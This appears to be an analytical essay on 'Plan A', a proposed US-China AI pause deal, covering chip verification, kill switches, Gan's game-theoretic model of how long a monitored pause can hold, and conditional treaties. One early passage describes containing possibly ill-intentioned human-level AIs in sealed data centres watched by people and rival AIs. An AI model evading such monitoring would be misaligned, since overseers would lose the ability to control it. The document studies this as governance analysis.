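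Plan A is written as a story because its authors think most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Writing a story is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it provides little evidence about how likely the plan is to work. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, complains that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which were included for realism.

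| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2030 | Monitoring begins. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived this year |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| 2035 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Development restarts and soon leads to superintelligence |

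The pause comes at that level because the authors think people could still contain AIs no cleverer than the best humans, even if those AIs had bad intentions. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the AIs would work in sealed data centres, watched by people and by AIs from other companies and countries, and would spend much of the pause on alignment research. He treats the restart date as less important, saying that it suits the narrative and that people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs ask them to.

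### Why 2029, and what should come first

Plan A tells a concrete story, so it needed a date. Mowshowitz reports that its authors expect AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election, and a new president could act on a bold plan the following year. In the story, Washington proposes the deal only after it sees several frightening new models and concludes that it is losing control. Until then, its analysts keep warning that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage.

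The authors would like to see something like Plan A soon and do not recommend that wait, because they are unsure how much time remains. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked about the team's forecasts, a member gave a median of 2028 or 2029 for advanced AI. If that is right, a deal in 2029 could easily come too late.

A deal may have to wait until the tools for checking data centres are ready, which Alexander says would take one to two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a post of 1 December 2026 by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, finds that they are not ready yet, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down until the tools were ready. A two-year project starting in January 2027 would finish just in time for a deal in early 2029.

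Companies could start sooner. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that they regularly report how much compute they spend on improving AI, on safety research and on serving customers, and let outside auditors check the figures. He argues that almost every rule for slowing down depends on such disclosures. Without them, a company could break Amodei's waiting period by using its new model for forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

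A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggested in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies move compute away from research on new capabilities, whose share falls from 66% to 20% in their example. They admit that basic auditing would fail against a company determined to cheat, but think that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that declared 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. American companies could begin without China's agreement, so waiting for a treaty is a poor reason to delay.

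### Data centres that the rival can inspect

Under the deal, the US and Chinese governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres. Each side could send auditors to the other's data centres. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, which should remove most of each side's fear that the other is racing in secret.

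The remaining fear is about the other 1.5%. In the team's model, a secret Chinese project has the computing power of 500,000 H100s, while the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. With 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else, the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That result depends heavily on the figure of 500,000 H100 equivalents. If one government held all of the missing 1.5%, it would have 3 million, six times as many. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures would leave about 5% of today's chips untraced. The same share of 200 million would be 10 million, and a project with that many could probably move much faster. Plan A is more confident about 2040, partly because it expects reliable lie detectors by then. It gives them about a two-in-three chance of working in a world that has paused at the level of top human experts.

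Inspection also creates a fear of attack, because each side learns exactly where the other's chips are. In 1946 the Soviets worried that American bombers would use a list of Soviet atomic sites. Plan A deliberately makes the chip sites easy to attack.

### Open research

Companies would have to publish their AI research while keeping the models private. Secrecy makes each side suspect that the other has found a much better algorithm, and it could leave one company in sole control of superintelligence. Publishing the research would let dozens of companies catch up.

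It should also slow the search for better algorithms, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy. Plan A is meant to make progress come mainly from adding chips, which governments can count and destroy. However, the first company to use a discovery still has an advantage, and researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, a co-author, conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

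Open research also helps anyone with a secret project, who can read about every advance without contributing anything. One commenter on the launch post preferred to limit advanced research to people with security clearance, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. So secrecy might keep the algorithm from everyone else for longer, but it would not protect the deal from the two parties most able to break it.

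### Two sets of regulators

Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other inspect their data centres. This would suit a president who opposes "globalist regulation", because it avoids a world authority of the kind Baruch wanted. It would also keep research out of a single giant project that one government might seize.

The drawback is that each side has to worry that the other's regulators will be lenient. A commenter imagines an Indian company whose new training method makes its model slightly cleverer. The Indian regulator approves the method, the American one is short of staff, and companies elsewhere copy the method before the two regulators have discussed it. He expects such a system to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. In the institutes' actual joint tests, even friendly agencies have spent a lot of time working out why their scores differed.

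The deal also needs a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would watch and destroy each other's compute, but contains almost nothing about how they would make decisions. Suppose the US wants to raise the ceiling on capabilities and China thinks the next models are unsafe. In the MIRI draft, each has a veto. In Plan A, without an agreed procedure, the last resort is to threaten the other side's data centres, which is far too drastic for a disagreement about test results.

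### Switches and data centres abroad

Plan A's answer to a collapse of the deal is called "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would build in places such as Canada, within easy reach of American forces.

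Without the switches, a government could sign the deal, build millions of chips under the deal's protection and then leave to race with them. The switches mean it would lose those chips if it left. This limits how far power can shift if the deal fails, and in Powell's model it is this kind of shift that stops the bargaining.

But each government then has to fear that its rival will switch off whatever runs on those chips, which by the mid-2030s might be most of the economy. Alexander reports that the scenario's yearly payment to each American citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, funded entirely by AI-driven growth. In a dispute over Taiwan, for example, China could threaten to withhold the messages. The threat would be more credible if China's own economy relied less on AI.

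The system also creates a risk of surprise attack. A government that secretly learned to forge the messages and could defend its sites might switch off the other side's chips while keeping its own. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, as with MIRVs. The system is stable only if each government is sure it could still disable the other's compute after losing its own.

Power could shift even if nobody broke the deal. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to China's would then double in just over three years and increase about ninefold in ten. The plan would therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that both countries monitor.

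### When a collapse is worse than having no deal

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, calls the compute that builds up under the deal "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed in 2035, companies would restart the race with far more chips than they had in 2029, and AI might improve itself much faster.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race is without a deal. Davidson observes that if the race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. If the risk is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would keep progress slow, the extra chips could raise it a lot. As a rough example, suppose the deal has an even chance of collapsing, and the risk is 5% if it holds and at least 50% if it collapses with all the new chips still in use. Suppose also that if somebody destroys the new chips, the risk returns to what it would have been without a deal.

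| | Risk without a deal is 99% | Risk without a deal is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 99% | 10% |
| Deal with no means of destroying the chips | 52% | 27.5% |
| Deal whose switches work in nine collapses out of ten | 52% | 9.5% |

Someone who expects disaster should want the deal with or without switches. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a deal without switches nearly triples that risk, and even good switches make the deal only slightly better than no deal. In this example, the switches have to work in at least seven out of eight collapses for the deal not to raise the risk. So people who doubt that AI is very dangerous would most need the switches to work, but they would also find it hardest to accept switches held by a rival.

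As an alternative, one commenter proposes that both governments destroy much of their stock of chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. He thinks rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would then take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal. The team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but they worry that 100,000 hidden chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, could be decisive in a world with hardly any.

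### Would either government sign?

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Mowshowitz replies to the objections that America or China would never agree by saying that anyone who believes this should work out an alternative. He adds that Washington's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. But restricting a dangerous model is a much smaller step than giving Beijing a switch over American data centres. In November 2026 the American government would not even let Chinese companies freely rent advanced chips.

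Plan A argues that China would agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A commenter replied that this confuses China's interests with those of Xi and his circle, who might lose power as ordinary people became rich. Another answered that losing the race would be even more dangerous for them. That argument holds only if Chinese leaders believe someone is about to win the race, and the same commenter thinks they see AI merely as an important economic and military technology. It would also be harder to persuade Washington to accept a tie, because the US is ahead.

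The host countries would also have to agree. Mowshowitz quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason was that American forces could easily destroy them. Mowshowitz thinks enough money would solve this. When a reader doubted that Mongolia's small power grid could cope, the team said that new power stations would be built alongside the data centres.

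### Power, algorithms and the size of the risk

Several critics called the chip controls an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the controls resemble the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He guesses that the controls would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so a 5% rise would offset less than two months of that decline.

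The comparison addresses the worry about surveillance of ordinary people better than the worry about power. No foreign government can shut down America's pharmacies, but under Plan A the US and Chinese governments would decide how capable everyone's AI may become. Alexander describes the other countries as observers without a real vote. The authors argue that the race they expect without a deal would concentrate power far more, by giving a handful of people, or even one person, the world's only superintelligences. Whether Plan A would spread power more widely therefore depends on what would happen without it.

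Better algorithms could defeat the pause if they let someone build superintelligence on a few hidden chips. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post says that such sudden leaps, using much less compute than the frontier, have been rare. That is somewhat reassuring for a five-year pause, but steady improvement would still weaken any limit based on compute, and open research would spread the improvements to everyone.

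Other critics think the plan addresses a danger that does not exist. The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who do not. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written, because people who used AIs to solve alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes that trying it would persuade leaders to shut development down completely, which the authors call Plan S.

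### Does reversibility make it safer to sign early?

A government that is unsure how dangerous AI is may put off an agreement until it knows more. It would lose less by signing early if it could undo the deal later. Plan A offers this option for chips, since the switches could remove what the parties had built under the deal.

Plan A cannot make the spread of knowledge reversible. If the deal collapsed, nobody could unpublish the research or forget where the data centres were. The American lead would also be gone, because companies in China and elsewhere would have caught up. One commenter fears that the world would go from one company that might build superintelligence to dozens. A failed deal might well leave China better off than no deal, but the United States would have given up the advantage that its leaders say they most want to keep.

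Leaving would also do a government more harm as time passed. A government that left in 2030 would lose few new chips, but by 2035 leaving might lose it much of its economy. The switches therefore protect the deal least in its first years, when China could read the American companies' research and then leave while losing little. American negotiators could reduce that risk by opening the research in stages, as each side put more of its chips under the other's control. Chinese negotiators might object that this kept the American lead in place for longer. The two sides would then be arguing about who should give up an advantage first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the atomic bomb in 1946.

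## How long a mutual pause can hold: Gan's model

During Plan A's five-year pause, both countries would keep adding chips, which would help either one race ahead if it cheated. Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause and works out how long each would have to respond to a secret advance by the other. This response window shrinks every month. In the paper's main example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months.

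### How long a leader can stand still

The model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

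T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares what the follower gains from copying with what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader halts.

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead, these figures imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13.

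Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead. To keep pace while the leader is moving, the follower has to gain about 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from copying and 3.4 from its own research. If the leader stopped and the follower kept up that speed, it would close the gap in six months. But it has less to copy as the gap shrinks, and by the time the gap is 50 points it gains only 10 a month. It closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the second.

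A leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead before the follower catches up. In the full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI improves. Gan sets the diffusion rate so that the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, and copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. In the simple version, an eight-month lead with the same catch-up time would put the share at 58%.

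Gan's model covers the period from the Automated Coder milestone, when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, to the point when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80% if both countries race. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months at the start, and uses that time for safety research, the chance falls to 29%, but the leader loses its entire lead.

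Some other unilateral slowdowns backfire. One rule, much like Amodei's waiting period, would make the leader's researchers work with AI models that are several months old. In Gan's model, this reduces the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower almost catches up.

A leader can also lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. This is some support for putting as much effort into protecting secrets as into controlling chips, though Gan doesn't compare how hard the two would be.

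A mutual pause can last longer than a year because neither side advances, so the gap between them stays the same. Gan estimates the risk at 7% after a two-year pause and 2.3% after a three-year pause. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country reaches the second milestone. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it reaches that milestone too, the risk is 79% with a two-year pause, compared with 99% for a race.

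### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether two governments would keep to such a pause. The table gives the payoffs before any spending on monitoring, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at a further 4. It expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If only one country advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the one that pauses gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

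This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. Suppose they pay for monitoring that would find evidence of cheating m times a month on average. If the honest country gets such evidence within its response window of w months, it can restart development, and both end up in a race. It will want to restart, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6.

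The chance that the cheater goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating then pays 3.2 with that probability and 1.0 otherwise, while complying pays 2.5. Complying is at least as good if

e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 1.5/2.2,

which means that

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The quantity ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.383/12 ≈ 0.032 findings a month to deter each other.

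Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above its gain from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. So m can be at most 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556. That is enough monitoring only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. It complies because a 32% chance of ending up in a race is just enough to cancel the attraction of winning. Even if the two countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, at the start of the pause they would have only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. A president who was unsure how much the rival valued control might find that unacceptable.

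Enough monitoring makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each country expects the other to cheat, each does better by racing, so a race remains an equilibrium even after they have signed an agreement and paid for the inspectors. The cost of 27 also covers only money and effort, not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which worries Coe and Vaynman.

### Why the window shrinks

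In the model, compute doubles every six months whether or not the countries have paused. They can use the new chips to serve customers and to do safety research. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

After two years of pause, each country has 16 times as much compute as it started with. If a follower begins to cheat at that point, it has the same gap to close as before, but its own research is four times as fast. Copying is no faster, so the catch-up time falls by about half rather than three quarters.

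| Month of the pause | Leader's time to respond (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's model, cooperation can't be sustained after month 18.9, because the window is then shorter than the critical 6.89 months. By month 24, both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the monitoring they need.

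In Powell's examples, the balance of power visibly shifts. In Gan's model, the gap between the two countries' AI models never changes, so a government that watched only the AI models would see no reason to worry. An inspection system that always takes ten months to discover cheating is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12, when the follower needs only 8.61 months.

The same reasoning is encouraging for short pauses. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If the pause is scheduled to end before then, the leader will still be ahead when it restarts, even if it hasn't detected the cheating.

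In the simulations, the follower can overtake the leader and still finish second, although Gan treats overtaking as decisive. A follower that cheats undetected through a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but then it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts in month 36 and still reaches the second milestone first, in month 39.6. So when the follower overtakes matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres.

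### What would move the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
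| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a follower that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so 31.8 is not really a breaking point. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day.

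The main example assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader, the simulated risk of a three-year pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

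This result is useful to negotiators because they can write a safety programme into a treaty without requiring either side to give up chips or reveal how far ahead it is. The size of the effect is less certain, since Gan applies a percentage from a simulation to an invented probability.

The result for unequal stakes complicates the American plan to negotiate from a longer lead. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond. But if it also makes the leader likely to win a race, the follower gains less from a mutual pause relative to what it could win by cheating. The pause is supportable only until month 2.9 when the leader's share of control is 60%, compared with month 25.7 when it is 45%. Gan considers the two effects separately, so the model doesn't show whether a longer lead would help overall.

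### Rivals that are closer together

The follower in the main example depends heavily on copying. Its own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. A follower with more compute would rely less on copying and would slow down less as it caught up. The next table keeps the lead at six months and changes only where the follower's progress comes from.

| Share of the follower's progress from copying | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
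|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 | Never supportable |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never supportable |

To deter a follower with equal compute, the countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for them to at least begin a pause.

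If the two countries have equally capable models, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so under the original definition of winning, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Gan then asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a cheater wins once it has made six months' worth of full-speed progress, a pause can never be supported. If it needs 12 months' worth, the pause can last until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

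The leader could cheat as well. The main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If that window shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader would be decisive, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to prefer the second figure, since China would bear the risk of an American breakout.

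### When the threat to restart is empty

The game gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulations a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance. At 80%, the threat to restart stops working. By restarting, a country could win back half of the control, worth 2, but it would have only a 20% chance of surviving to enjoy it. The expected gain of 0.4 is less than the extra 0.6 it would spend on development, so it would rather let the cheater win. Monitoring would not deter a cheater who knows this.

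Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, restarting the race becomes worthwhile, so monitoring can deter violations. The shrinking window then ends cooperation after month 10.4. On these assumptions, the threat of a restart can support the agreement for only about four months, and something else has to hold it together for the first six.

A much safer race would not help a pause last either. If full-speed development by the leader carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between the two countries would carry a 28% risk. The threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but a pause would be worth so little that the countries would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

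The 18.9-month figure depends on racing being dangerous enough that governments want to avoid it, but safe enough that threatening to race is still worthwhile. Gan acknowledges this and calls the payoffs illustrative. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust, because it follows from growing compute and does not depend on how much governments value survival or control.

### Plan A's five years

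Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A must pass. In the main example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, less than a third of a five-year pause. Under Gan's equations, halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to about 36 months, and adding matched safety research would extend it to about 42. For cooperation to last the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, because the response window would by then be little more than a month. A government that needed a month to restart would have almost no time to detect anything.

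The cost of 27 is invented, so a cost one-sixth as large may be realistic. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with the stakes, but it leaves out the cost of looking for hidden chips.

The example is too favorable to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* in two respects. Gan's pause begins at the first milestone, while the pause in *Plan A* begins around the second, where AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. *Plan A* would also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier before the pause, so the rivals would be near equals and the shorter dates would apply.

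But Gan's cheater has far more compute than a cheater would have under Plan A. It can secretly run its usual research programme, and its compute keeps doubling, while a secret project under Plan A would have only hidden chips. This is the main reason *Introducing Plan A* allows a cheater more than a decade, while Gan allows 12 months.

Gan's formula for equal rivals can be adapted to this kind of project. Suppose that 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, that full speed means using 100 million H100s for research, and that the project never gets new chips.

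| Hidden H100s | Share of the chips used for research | Time to gain a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.5% | About 20 years |
| 3 million | 3% | About 8 years |
| 10 million | 10% | About 4.6 years |

The first row is the secret project in Plan A's own model. The second is a project using all of the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's investigators would miss, and the third is one using 5% of the world's chips. Only the third project would finish within the five-year pause, and only if it started almost immediately. The figures are rough because Gan's formula describes progress from the first milestone.

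The hidden stock in this example does not grow, so the response window does not shrink. How long the pause can hold therefore depends on how fast the compute that a cheater can secretly use grows. As long as inspectors keep track of new chips, Plan A's pause could hold despite secret cheating for much longer than 18.9 months.

Better detection would do little against open cheating, because everyone would already know about it. A government could seize the data centres on its own territory and use all the chips it had added during the pause, the "dry tinder" that worries Forethought. Plan A's answer is to threaten to disable or destroy the chips. Gan's game leaves out that threat, since the only response it allows is to restart.

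If that threat could be carried out within days, a short response window would matter much less. But like the threat to restart, it deters only if the other side believes it.

Governments could also keep a pause supportable for longer by building fewer chips. Between equal rivals, where the window at the start is 12 months, Gan's formula gives a last supportable date of month 12.4 if compute doubles every six months. If compute doubled once a year, the date would be about month 22. If it stopped growing, the window would never shrink. Plan A would add chips to rely less on better algorithms and to run AI for safety research. Those reasons are weaker during a pause in which capabilities are not supposed to advance and the countries already have far more chips than they started with.

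Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A gives its deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 28% over any five years. The pause comes in the second half of the deal, when, by Gan's reasoning, each further year of chip-building makes a collapse more dangerous.

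### Signing late

The months of pause are counted from when both countries stop, so governments that negotiate for 19 months have not thereby missed their chance. During negotiations, the leader keeps advancing while the follower tries to catch up. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, whereas after two years of pause it is 5.74 months.

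If nothing else changed, countries that signed at the worst moment of the race would still start with a window longer than the critical 6.89 months. That window would be about two months shorter than if they had signed at the beginning, so their pause would probably fail sooner, though Gan does not calculate when.

A late agreement could last longer than an early one if the parties used the delay to make monitoring cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window from 6.89 months to 3.45, which more than makes up for starting at 9.9 months instead of 12. This is the model's best support for waiting for better verification.

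Gan assumes that 18 months of full-speed development by the leader carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, with a quarter of the cumulative danger in the first 15 months and the rest in the last three. On those figures, a government that waited 15 months for cheaper monitoring would accept about a 29% chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI alone, and would have very little time left to sign. Under the same assumptions, a short delay near the beginning adds much less risk than one near the end, but a government would have to know whether it was near the beginning or the end.

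Gan's model applies only once AI has reached the first milestone. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for that between 2027 and 2030, so the model cannot show what Washington and Beijing lose by putting off a deal in 2026. Some members think that slowing down aggressively now would clearly be good, and others think it would make little difference. One argument for waiting to slow down is that a month of delay is worth more later, when AI can do more of the safety research.

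The group also gives practical reasons to start early. A government that plans to act at a milestone may change its mind before then, or may recognise the milestone only after AI has passed a more dangerous one. Slowing down a little now would set a precedent and teach officials how to do it, so all the members support trying moderate limits immediately. Gan's model includes none of these effects, which are at least as relevant to the date of signing as anything in it.

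In the variant that becomes supportable at month 6.1, the first six months are spent in a pause, with both countries doing safety research while their models stay as they are. Six more months of racing would also produce some safety research, but along with more dangerous models, so this variant is not a reason to wait six months before signing.

Gan's simulation of the race does not distinguish hidden chips from declared ones, so delay could do more harm than the 9.9-month figure reflects if either side uses the time to hide chips.

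## Conditional, temporary and staged agreements

Governments unwilling to commit to a years-long halt in AI development might accept an agreement that requires less of them at first. They could agree to limits that take effect only if models become dangerous, or that expire on a set date. They could also begin with disclosures, or promise to act only if enough other countries do. Each design addresses a particular reason for waiting but brings its own problems.

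### Signing now and pausing later

In a conditional agreement, the parties sign now, but the limits bind only when a stated event occurs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes such a treaty, which would have to include the United States and China. Some duties would begin immediately. Any developer training a model above a compute threshold would have to let public inspectors test the model during training and examine its inner workings. Private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

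Only the pause is conditional. If AI safety institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible for the developer would have to stop the model's development.

This design suits governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls this the problem of timing. Suppose limits do a country 10 units of harm if they take effect, and prevent 100 units of harm if models become dangerous within five years. One government puts the chance of models becoming dangerous in that time at 5% and another at 60%. The table shows how much each expects to gain over having no agreement.

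| | Government that expects 5% | Government that expects 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Limits now | −5 | 50 |
| Conditional limits, perfect trigger | 4.5 | 54 |
| Conditional limits, trigger misses half of the dangerous cases | 2.25 | 27 |

The sceptical government refuses limits today but accepts conditional ones because it expects them never to take effect, so two governments with conflicting forecasts can sign the same text. The sceptic would sign if the trigger were perfect, and would still sign if it thought there was a chance of just under half that the institutes would raise a false alarm. The worried government worries more that the trigger will miss a real danger. If the trigger could miss one, it would much prefer limits now, though it would still choose a poor trigger over no agreement.

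The institutes might not agree that the event had happened. The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit where Scholefield and Barten work, argued in TIME in November 2024 that the institutes should decide because they are expert and independent of the companies. But they are not independent of their governments. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may have clearance to test sensitive parts of a model only if it comes from the institute's own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, knowing that a bad result would halt their own side.

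The voting rule also matters a great deal. Suppose two honest institutes test a model independently, and each misses 30% of dangers and raises a false alarm about 10% of safe models. If either can order a pause, they miss 9% of the dangers and pause 19% of the safe models. If both have to agree, they pause only 1% of the safe models but miss 51% of the dangers. Letting either institute order a pause is safer, but it also lets a government that is behind use its institute to hold back the leader.

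The treaty would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince the institutes that a model was safe enough. The TIME article suggests keeping the risk of losing control below 0.002% a year, which it describes as the standard for nuclear reactors. To show this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without losing control. Anyone who certified a model would therefore have to rely on theory and assumptions, which a rival government could dispute.

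Scholefield and colleagues review the work of Luca Righetti, who recommends designing tests with results that would persuade politicians. For example, researchers could run a randomised trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon. A model that merely answers biology questions well may not be dangerous.

The trigger could also come too late. When the Existential Risk Observatory posted its article on the forum LessWrong as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. Scher and colleagues similarly object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they would rather set the limits too early than too late.

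People may not react well to warnings either. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe but did not know the exact amount needed. In one version, a warning narrowed the range of possible amounts, and $132 would have guaranteed a group's safety. The researchers concluded that groups do not reliably act cautiously even with such a warning.

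A party may also abandon its promise as the condition comes closer to being met. Anthropic has withdrawn one conditional promise to stop training. A conditional promise is easy to make while the condition seems remote, so a government's signature is weak evidence that it would keep the promise.

Negotiators can reduce these dangers by choosing a trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a model passing a specified test of hacking ability. They can also agree that training stops while the institutes are arguing, so that a dispute prolongs the pause instead of allowing training to continue. The sceptical government would lose more from false alarms, but it could still find the treaty worth signing.

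### End dates, exits and the conditions for lifting limits

Some governments put off an agreement because they fear being stuck with it. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none contains conditions for ending because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly contain provisions for an unhappy member to leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal |
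|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
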